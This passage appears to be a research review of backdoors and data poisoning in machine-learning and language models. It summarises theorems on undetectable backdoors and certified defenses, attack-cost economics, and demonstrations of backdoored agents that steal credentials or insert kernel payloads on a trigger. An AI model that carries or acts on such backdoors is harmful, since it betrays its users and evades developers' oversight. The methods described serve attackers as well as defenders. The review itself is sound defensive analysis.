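The query-access result uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the model that checks whether one part of an application is a valid signature for the rest. Ordinary applications essentially never contain a valid signature, so the model treats them normally. To find an application that the backdoored model treats differently, the bank would have to forge a signature. Forgery is infeasible if one-way functions exist, which are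 functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. An expert with full access to the model might notice the extra component, since the company doesn't try to hide it, but still couldn't produce an application that triggers it.

To fool a bank with full access to the network, the company trains honestly on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. The numbers look random but contain a hidden pattern, and adding the key to an application exploits this pattern to flip the decision. For one type of network, the bank would have to solve lattice problems to notice the pattern. These problems concern grids of points in many dimensions and underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. For the other type, the bank would have to find a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other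 in a large random graph, which is the planted clique problem. The key is the same for every application, so anyone who compares one altered application with its original can learn the key.

These full-access results cover few real models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A later method can hide backdoors in language models, but it relies on cryptographic tools that are still impractical. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks. Even a test with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish their backdoored networks from networks without a backdoor. But the first layer has to consist of random numbers that training never changes, which isn't how developers normally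 build language models. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that mislead the model at least as well.

These results don't show that poisoning alone can plant an undetectable backdoor. In the proofs, the company either writes part of the model directly or chooses the random numbers, and a poisoner can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning would fail, because statistical tests can pick up the traces it leaves. They didn't prove this, and the poison in *Phantom Transfer* later got past filters that look for unusual clusters of examples.

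### Why a poisoner can't keep a secret rule

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a backdoor that is set off by any message satisfying a secret rule, so the attacker can always write a new trigger. The model learns the rule from the poisoned examples. The paper proves that a defender with as many examples, correctly labeled as triggers or ordinary messages, can learn it too by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

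Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the text, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when learning the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof assumes that the attacker's secret reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, and doesn't cover an attacker who uses the secret to craft the poisoned text. The defender also needs labeled triggers, so the theorem mostly helps a developer who is already investigating an attack.

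### Judging one input at a time

Since it can be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender only has to judge whether one particular input is the trigger. The model is a function that answers yes or no, and the game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function *f* and a probability distribution over inputs.
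2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses an altered function *f*\*. It must give the opposite answer to *f* on the trigger, but it may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

The defender sees the function's full description, and the attacker knows the defender's method. The defender's chance of winning is called the confidence, and it is 50% if the defender guesses.

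The random trigger in step 2 makes defense possible. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and every allowed function returns yes for exactly one of them. If the attacker could choose *f* after seeing the trigger, they would choose the function that returns yes for the trigger, then pick an *f*\* that returns yes for some other random input instead. The defender would receive a function that returns yes for one random input, along with a different input. This is almost always what they receive in the honest case too, so they could do no better than guess.

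When the attacker has to choose *f* before the random trigger is drawn, *f* almost certainly returns "no" on that trigger, so the altered function must return "yes". An unaltered function returns "yes" on only one in a million random inputs, so the defender can treat every "yes" as an attack and almost always win.

Attackers choose their own triggers, so this assumption fails in practice. They can look for a trigger that suits the model, such as one that resembles a pattern the model would have learned anyway.

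### How flexible the model is

The defender's chances also depend on how flexible the allowed functions are. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the allowed functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

For example, suppose every allowed function returns yes for numbers above some cutoff and no for the rest. Some cutoffs give yes for 5 and others give no, but no cutoff gives yes for 3 and no for 5. In any other pair, too, no cutoff gives yes for only the smaller number. The VC dimension is therefore 1. If the functions can instead return yes for the numbers inside any one interval and no for the rest, it is 2.

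Writing *d* for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve a confidence of

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d* × *ε*))

where Θ stands for a constant factor that they don't pin down. The confidence tends to 1 exactly when *ε* is small compared with 1/*d*.

An extreme case shows why flexibility helps the attacker. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and the allowed functions include every possible pattern of answers, so *d* is 1,000. The attacker picks a pattern at random and flips the answer on the trigger, which is 1/*d* of the inputs. The result is also a random pattern, so the defender can't distinguish it from one that wasn't altered.

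With a less flexible class, the defender can relearn the function. They draw a small random sample of inputs, record the function's outputs, and learn a new function from that sample alone. If the sample contains none of the altered inputs, the new function should give the same output on the trigger as *f* would have. The defender repeats this with many samples and takes the majority vote of the new functions on the suspicious input. If the vote differs from the function's own output, the input is probably the trigger.

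Each sample has to be much larger than *d*, or the defender can't learn the function from it. It also has to be smaller than 1/*ε*, or it will probably include altered inputs. Both conditions can hold only if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. If *d* is 100 and the attacker alters one input in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs satisfy both, and the proof shows that the defender has at most about a 0.15% chance of losing.

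A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters, so a large language model's is probably in the billions at least. The theorem therefore guarantees little unless the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion. A trigger made of several random words might be that rare, but a topic or a date would not be. However, the VC dimension may understate the defender's chances, because it depends on every function the network could represent, and ordinary training probably produces much more regular ones.

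### Defenders with limited computing power

The method behind this formula can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

Some classes of functions cannot be defended efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guess when the class is circuits of logic gates whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and also an efficient form of indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behavior was scrambled. In the proof, the attacker starts with a scrambled circuit whose answers look random, reverses its answer on the trigger,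 and scrambles the result.

Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defense works for every possible network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction, though a trained network may be hard to interpret for other reasons. They also note that anyone with the key used to build their backdoor could easily detect it. Similarly, developers who keep their training data might be able to find a backdoor that they couldn't find from the model alone.

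A defender can sometimes succeed without relearning anything. A decision tree answers by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 endpoints and all inputs are equally likely. The chance that a random input needs 20 or more questions is then at most

1,000 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.1%

If the original tree reaches its answer on the trigger in *a* questions and the altered tree in *b*, they disagree on at least 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of all inputs. An attacker who may change the answer on only one input in a trillion, or about 1/2⁴⁰, therefore needs *a* + *b* to be about 40 or more. The trigger is random, so *a* is almost always below 20 and *b* must be above 20. The defender can flag any input that takes 20 or more questions. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defenses that examine how a neural network reaches its answer, but they have few examples so far.

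### Guarantees by voting

Voting can also protect a model while it trains. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate slices and trains one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each item to a slice based only on the item's content, so adding one poisoned item affects only one model. All the models then vote on the answer to each question.

Suppose 1,000 models vote, with 700 for one answer, 200 for another, and the rest scattered. In the worst case, each poisoned item takes over one model and moves its vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The number of poisoned items that cannot change the answer is therefore about

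(700 − 200) / 2 = 250

After 249 changes, the leader still wins by 451 votes to 449, but 250 changes produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule decides. Altering an existing item counts as two changes because the new version may land in a different slice, so the guarantee covers only about 125 alterations.

The developer can calculate this guarantee without clean data. If the votes are 700 to 200 and the data contains at most 249 planted items, the winning answer would have been the same without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't work on models trained without the poison.

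This defense is well suited to attacks that need a fixed number of documents, because a larger dataset can let it withstand more poisoned ones. If each model needs a million documents to do its job, a billion documents make 1,000 slices and ten billion make 10,000. If the votes split in the same proportions, the number of poisoned documents the defense is guaranteed to withstand rises from about 250 to about 2,500.

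The guarantee is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a single poisoned item can change a model's vote. If each model needed 250 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant at least 62,500 to change 250 votes.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the largest attack for which the method guarantees correct answers on at least half the test images.

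| Images | Slices | Accuracy without an attack | Added or deleted items tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, since under half were correct anyway |

The digits are so easy that a model can learn them from a few dozen examples. For the photos, more slices made the models so much worse that the guarantee shrank.

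Splitting the training data this way would make a language model much worse. Dividing 15 trillion tokens among 1,000 models leaves 15 billion for each, about as many as the smallest model in *Agentic Backdoors* had. The developer would also have to run all 1,000 models to answer each request. A fact that appears in only 20 documents would reach at most 20 of the models, and the rest would outvote them.

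Voting is more plausible in post-training, where many models can start from the same pretrained one, though the guarantee then doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts voting to text. A vote on a single word isn't enough, because changing one word alters what the models are likely to write next. Many changes are also harmless, such as starting cleaning advice with "To" instead of "You", whereas advice to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous.

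They therefore also calculate how many poisoned items an attacker would need to produce a particular harmful word or phrase. If 700 models vote for one word, 200 for another and none for the harmful word, the attacker has to change about 350 votes to make the harmful word win, compared with 250 for the runner-up. In tests with practical backdoor attacks, voting reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main obstacle is still the computation needed to run so many models, and versions that needed less gave weaker guarantees.

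### The best possible guarantee

A cleverer method might seem likely to avoid these costs, but there are limits to how much better it could do. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who knows which input they want the model to get wrong and can replace a share *η* of the training data. If some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error rate that a learner can guarantee is proportional to

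*d* × *η*

where *d* is again the VC dimension. A form of partition and vote achieves this, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Christiano and colleagues adapted this proof for their own game.

With a fixed number of poisoned items, *η* falls as the dataset grows, so more data helps the defender if the model stays the same size. But developers usually make models larger as they collect more data. If *d* grows in proportion to the dataset, *d* × *η* stays the same and the extra data doesn't help. This is a limit on the worst case and doesn't explain why 250 documents worked at every model size, but it is consistent with that result.

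The guarantee is weaker when no function fits the data perfectly, which is the usual situation. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) finds that the smallest increase in error that randomized learners can achieve is then proportional to the square root of *d* × *η*. If *d* × *η* is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, a hundred times as large.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes, more generally, that a learner that needs *n* clean examples to get a prediction right can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a dataset of *N*. If the conjecture is true, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense. Any defense would then struggle to protect knowledge that takes many examples to learn or appears in few documents.

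### Backdoors that look like natural patterns

Voting treats rare facts and rare poison alike because both appear in few documents. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every defense faces a version of this problem. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model toward calling it a cat. The training pictures were plausible and correctly labeled, so a detector would need some other basis for classifying cats in hats as an attack.

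Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. If a model is trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make the model classify the whole picture as a tennis ball, just as a planted trigger would.

Without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can separate planted patterns from natural ones. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind several kinds of defense. Some detectors rely on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones inside the model, and others rely on the trigger being small or having a particular shape. Voting relies on useful patterns appearing in more examples than the attacker can plant. An attacker who knows which assumption a defense depends on can try to violate it.

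The detector in "Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data, meaning the one for which an extra example changes the model most. The paper argues that if some natural pattern is stronger, an attacker could use that one instead, so a defender has no reason to care more about the planted pattern.

The argument is less discouraging for developers than it sounds, because they often don't need to know where a pattern came from. If a phrase makes a coding model write insecure programs, the developer should fix it even if nobody planted it. But the developer may have no clear reason to remove a slight preference for one company.

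*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) links vulnerability to backdoors with a model's capacity to memorize, which is roughly the number of unusual inputs it can learn arbitrary answers to while still handling ordinary inputs correctly. Large language models have a lot of this capacity and need it to learn rare facts.

### Attackers who cannot see the data

*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) compares two versions of a poisoning game. In one, the attacker sees the clean training data before writing the poison. In the other, the attacker has to write the poison knowing only the learning method and the distribution the data will come from.

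The learner tries to work out which features of the data matter, such as which patient characteristics affect a disease. It uses LASSO, a standard statistical method that discards features with little effect. The attacker wants it to select the wrong features. In a small dataset with very many features, an irrelevant one will often come close to being selected by chance, and a little poisoned data can get it selected. An attacker who sees the data can find that feature, but one who doesn't has to guess.

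Deng and colleagues prove that the advantage of seeing the data can be arbitrarily large. In some settings, an attacker who sees the data succeeds at least 99% of the time, while one who doesn't succeeds at most 1% of the time with the same amount of poison. In experiments with 300 rows of random data and 500,000 features, attackers who couldn't see the data needed much more poison on average. On two noisy real datasets, seeing half of the data wasn't enough to identify the most vulnerable feature. Partial knowledge helped more on images of handwritten digits.

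This gives developers a reason to keep their datasets private, and it supports the view that attackers lose something by committing early. But it applies to attacks that exploit an accidental weakness in the data. Someone who plants a backdoor doesn't need to find one, because they teach the model a new association. The attackers in the 250-document experiments didn't have to tailor their poison to the rest of the dataset, so secrecy would probably have done little to stop them.

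### Where the assumptions fail

About as many theorems favor the attacker as the defender, but each depends on an assumption that is often false when an outsider poisons a language model.

| Result | Side it helps | What often fails in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Some backdoors are undetectable (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Attacker | Poisoners don't control the training process |
| Defenders can relearn a secret trigger rule (Kaneko) | Defender | Defenders rarely have labeled triggers before an attack |
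| Defenders can recognize triggers that affect few enough inputs (Christiano and colleagues) | Defender | Attackers choose their own triggers, and large models are very flexible |
| No efficient defense works for all circuits (Christiano and colleagues) | Attacker | Ordinary training is unlikely to produce obfuscated circuits |
| Voting limits what a fixed amount of poison can do (Levine and Feizi) | Defender | Developers train one model on all the data |
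| Planted patterns can look natural (Khaddaj and colleagues) | Attacker | Developers know some of the behaviors they don't want |
| Attackers who can't see the data can be much weaker (Deng and colleagues) | Defender | Backdoors don't usually depend on the rest of the data |

The result on undetectable backdoors is much more relevant to a company that buys or downloads a finished model, because the supplier controls the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could provide the random numbers for training and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The buyer must also know what the training program should be, and many buyers turn to a supplier because they lack that knowledge.

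## What attack and defense cost, and who pays

A company that installs a backdoored model may lose far more than the supplier that could have prevented the attack. Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that mismatches like this explain many security failures. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong. British banks could usually leave the customer with the loss, and they became careless. They had more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

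Anderson and Tyler Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, concluded that systems are especially likely to fail when the people who guard them don't suffer from the failure. AI developers are partly in that position. If a backdoored coding model puts security flaws into thousands of programs, the model's developer loses customers and some of its reputation, but the companies that run those programs probably suffer most of the damage.

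### Weakest links and best shots

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Hal Varian found that how much effort people put into protecting a shared system depends on how their efforts combine. The three ways of combining effort that he studied roughly match three stages of defending against poisoning.

| Case | What security depends on | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The least careful participant | Data collection |
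| Total effort | Everyone's efforts added together | Filtering |
| Best shot | The single most effective participant | Auditing a widely used model |

An attacker can target the least careful supplier or website that a developer collects data from. Varian found that when security depends on the weakest link, the participant with the least to gain from security, relative to its cost, sets the level of security for everyone. Adding participants increases the risk. If each supplier has a 1% chance of letting poison through, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 10 suppliers and about 63% with 100.

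Filtering is closer to the total-effort case in Varian's model, because each filter can remove some of what the others miss. In that case, the participant with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work, and the rest free-ride. Small developers free-ride when they train on a public dataset that someone else has filtered, and large ones free-ride on Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who remove vandalism that would otherwise end up in training data.

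When many people use the same model, one competent auditor can protect all of them by finding and publicly reporting a backdoor that a thousand mediocre audits might miss. But each user has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the competent audit.

### Poisoning an image dataset for $60

The best-known estimate of what a poisoning attack costs comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users must download the images from those addresses. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later downloaders receive from it. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

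To test whether so little control over the data was useful, the researchers trained a model on a private copy in which they had replaced 1,000 images. An attacker could have bought the domains hosting those images for $1,000 in total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a harmless image more than 90% of the time.

In this attack, the poisoner acts after the people who compiled the dataset have checked it, so a developer that relies on their checks will miss the poisoning. To catch it, the developer has to inspect the copy it downloaded.

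Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each original image, so that downloaders could discard any image that had changed. Six of the ten datasets they studied now include fingerprints, and the researchers added an optional fingerprint check to the most popular download tool. But three datasets released after their paper first appeared did not include fingerprints.

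The fingerprints are cheap to publish, but checking images against them can discard much of a dataset. One older dataset had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those still matched the originals, often because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. A strict check would discard about 62% of the available images to block an attack that costs $60.

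Wikipedia could use a cheaper defense by holding each snapshot of the site for a day and applying editors' corrections before releasing it. Snapshots can otherwise preserve vandalism that editors soon reverse, and Carlini and colleagues based the 6.5% estimate cited in the 250-document study on this weakness. The risk is higher in many other languages, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%, though the researchers doubt that an attacker could reach such rates before being blocked. A day's wait would exclude about 90% of the vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait, so the defender would gain most of the benefit of acting after the attacker.

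### Backdoored models for under $100

The cheapest demonstrations of 2026 used open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned one in July, in about an hour and for less than $100. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) adds that ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model run an attacker's code, whereas an agent in the *SilentCall* experiments needed about 750 to learn to leak credentials. But someone who controls all of the fine-tuning can repeat the examples as often as necessary, so the figure of ten is a poor guide to how many a poisoner would have to slip into another company's data.

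Other demonstrations were about as cheap. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50. The model worked normally as a coding agent until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one person made several backdoored models with a single graphics chip, training each for between 14 minutes and a few hours. The models inserted a potentially malicious payload every time they edited the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and behaved normally on every other task in the tests.

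An attacker may not need to poison the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a backdoored one. These edits are made to a finished model, so searching the training data would not reveal them. However, Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could spot the unusual edits.

These prices cover making a backdoored model but not getting anyone to use it. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a modified copy has a different fingerprint from the official release, so users who insist on the official version are safe from it. The attacker would have to trick people into downloading the copy, break into the developer's account or work for the developer. Any of these could cost much more than $100.

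### When an attack is worth its price

An attacker who cares only about the payoff will go ahead if

chance of success × gain > cost

Suppose, for illustration, that planting each document costs $1. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor would then cost $250. A filter with 99% recall would raise the cost to $25,000, because the attacker would have to plant 25,000 documents for 250 to survive. The table uses made-up gains to show which attackers would still find the attack worthwhile if it worked half the time.

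| Attacker | Gain from a successful attack | Expected gain | Worth $250? | Worth $25,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | $1,000 worth of amusement | $500 | Yes | No |
| Small-time criminal | $20,000 | $10,000 | Yes | No |
| Organized criminal group | $1 million | $500,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence agency | $100 million | $50 million | Yes | Yes |

The filter stops pranksters and small-time criminals but not attackers with more to gain. How much they gain also depends on what the backdoor does. Making a model produce gibberish is worth little to a criminal. Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) of a more worrying possibility, a trigger phrase that makes a model abandon its safety training. That backdoor would be worth more, but it might take more documents to plant.

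The price of $1 per document could be far too low or too high. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker needs about 760 attempts for every document that reaches the training set, so $1 allows only about an eighth of a cent per attempt. If each attempt cost one cent, 250 documents would cost $1,900. The filter would raise that to $190,000, which would stop more criminals but still not a state.

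Better recall alone is unlikely to make the attack too expensive for a state. The filter would need a recall of 99.9995% to raise the attack's cost to $50 million, which is what the intelligence agency expects to gain. At that recall, the agency would have to plant 50 million documents and would have trouble hiding that many. But it would more likely pay someone who works for a supplier, or pay experts to write poison that the filter misses. With such poison, 250 documents might be enough.

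Attackers may also have to consider punishment. The condition then becomes

chance of success × gain > cost + chance of exposure × penalty

A data supplier might lose a $5 million contract if the developer discovered its poison. A 10% chance of exposure would then add $500,000 to the expected cost of the attack, twenty times what the filter adds in the example. Good records strengthen this deterrent, as they do against insiders, because they can help the developer trace poison discovered years later. Anonymous pranksters and foreign intelligence agencies have much less to fear from exposure, so the threat works best against suppliers and insiders, who are often best able to get around filters.

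### How much a defender should spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, provide the standard model of how much to spend on defense. Let *v* be the chance of a successful attack if the defender spends nothing, *L* the loss it would cause, and *S*(*z*) the chance that remains after the defender spends *z*. The defender's net benefit is

(*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*

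The defender should keep spending until another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million loss, an expected loss of $10 million, and each $1 million of defense halves the remaining chance. The first million reduces the expected loss by $5 million, the second by $2.5 million, the third by $1.25 million and the fourth by $625,000, which is less than it costs. The best budget is about $2.8 million, or 28% of the original expected loss, and it leaves a 1.4% chance of a successful attack.

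More generally, suppose every dollar reduces the remaining chance by the same proportion, so that *S*(*z*) = *v* × *e*⁻ᵏᶻ for some constant *k*. The best budget, as a share of the expected loss, is then

ln(*x*) / *x*, where *x* = *k* × *v* × *L*

Here *x* is how many dollars the first dollar of defense saves. If *x* is below 1, the defender should spend nothing. If *x* is very large, defense works so well that a small budget is enough. The share of the expected loss worth spending on defense peaks in between, at 1/*e*, or about 37%, when *x* is about 2.7. Gordon and Loeb showed that the same limit holds for another broad family of functions.

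In the same model, Anderson's mismatch can remove the developer's financial reason to spend on defense. Suppose the developer in the example would bear only $10 million of the $100 million loss, and its users would bear the rest. The developer's expected loss would then be $1 million, and its first dollar of defense would save it only about 69 cents. Its best budget would therefore fall from $2.8 million to zero, even though the total possible loss is still $100 million.

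Gordon and Loeb's model excludes catastrophic losses and is hard to apply to them. Suppose a backdoor could do $100 billion of damage, and the chance of this is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between $10 million and $1 billion, so the 37% limit is between $3.7 million and $370 million. Without good data on past attacks, a developer can't narrow this range much. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that point. The model is also based only on average losses, whereas a government might reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster.

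Poisoning may also break the model's assumption that each dollar of defense achieves less than the one before. Suppose an attacker plants 2,000 documents and needs 250 to survive. A filter with 80% recall leaves 400, so the attack still succeeds, while one with 90% recall leaves 200 and stops it. All of the benefit comes from raising recall from 80% to 90%. Jan Willemson (2006) found that the 37% limit fails even for some functions that meet Gordon and Loeb's general conditions. The best budget can then be as much as half of the expected loss, and under slightly looser conditions it can approach the whole loss. The 37% figure is therefore not a reliable ceiling on what a developer should spend to prevent the worst attacks.

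### Developers and downstream users

The cost of inspecting training data matters much less to a developer with many users. If inspecting 15 trillion tokens with a small model costs about $750,000, a developer with 100 million users pays less than a cent per user. A company that builds on someone else's model has fewer users to spread the cost over, but also less data to inspect.

| | Training data it can inspect | Can it inspect the model's weights? |
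|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | All of it, if it has kept complete records | Yes |
| Company that fine-tunes a downloaded model | Only the fine-tuning data | Yes |
| Company that downloads a finished model | Usually none | Yes |
| Company that uses a closed model over the internet | None | No |

In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warned about poisoned datasets and checkpoints, which threaten the companies in the middle of this table. A company that fine-tunes on a downloaded dataset can at least screen the examples before training. If the poison is in the checkpoint, the company has to audit the model or trust whoever supplied it.

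Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that this leaves companies worse off than when they buy ordinary software. Experts can take a program apart and work out everything it does, but nobody can do this with a large model's weights. As a security company, Semgrep has a commercial interest in the problem, and TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Paxton-Fear works for Semgrep as an advocate.

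Flyingpenguin replies that having the weights at least makes an audit possible, while customers of a closed model can't inspect anything and may not notice when the provider changes it. It cites detectors built by Anthropic, which almost perfectly recognized when backdoored models the company had made itself were about to misbehave. This is only weak evidence that such detectors would catch backdoors that someone else planted and tried to hide. Being able to audit a downloaded model is also of little use to a company without the expertise to do it. Customers of a closed model have to rely entirely on the developer, but the developer may be much better at auditing than they are.

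The same post suggests checking a model by retraining it from documented data, much as programmers can rebuild a program to check for tampering. This requires the data to be public as well as the weights. It would also cost as much as the original training, about $36 million in the example of a 400-billion-parameter model, and companies download models to avoid that expense. Retraining could reveal that someone had altered the model after training, but if the documented data was poisoned, the new model would have the backdoor too.

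Anderson's 2001 paper gives a reason to doubt that competition will solve the problem. If buyers can't tell a carefully checked product from an unchecked one, they won't pay more for it, and the supplier that paid for the checks loses money. Economists call this a market for lemons. Semgrep wants independent auditors who can examine a developer's data, filters and training. If 1,000 companies each paid $50,000 to audit the same model, they would spend $50 million in total, but sharing one audit would cost each of them $50. Someone would still have to organize the audit and stop companies from using the results without paying.

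### Attempts so far

Only some attempts to poison AI systems have demonstrably succeeded. Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases, two of which were research studies. One was by Carlini and colleagues, who didn't poison any public dataset or edit Wikipedia, and the other was the warfarin attack. The remaining cases in the table are DeepSeek's R1 and the activists' campaign against AI.

| Case | What people did | Known effect on a model |
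|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot (2016) | Users sent it offensive messages | It quickly became offensive |
| DeepSeek's R1 (2025) | A security researcher planted text in public code repositories | Users could get around its safety training |
| Pravda Network | Operators placed manipulated content in open sources | Unclear |
| Anti-AI campaign (2026) | Activists fed corrupted text to web crawlers | None shown |

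Tay learned from its users while it talked to them, so Microsoft could not inspect the data first. Tay is therefore a poor example for judging models whose developers collect data months before training.

The Pravda Network's content could reach a chatbot through training data or through a web search the chatbot runs while answering a question, so a chatbot that repeats the network's claims may never have trained on them. The remedy depends on the route, because a developer can block a website from search results immediately but can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

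The activists TechRadar describes are far from making chatbots useless. The 564 documents that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl would be fewer than one in a million documents in a billion-document dataset, too few to do much general damage. A simple backdoor could take fewer than 564 documents, but they would all have to teach the same response to the same trigger, and the activists' varied nonsense doesn't do that.

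There is little public evidence of quieter attacks. When Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs of the attack they had described, they found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was only using it to show advertisements. As of July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. But Banerjee warns that the most successful sabotage may never become public, because victims are reluctant to admit it and attackers have no reason to reveal it.

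This warning applies to some attackers more than others. If activists had made ChatGPT useless, everyone would know, so the lack of reports is good evidence that they haven't. But it is very weak evidence that no intelligence agency has planted a backdoor for use in a future crisis, because the agency would keep the backdoor hidden until then.
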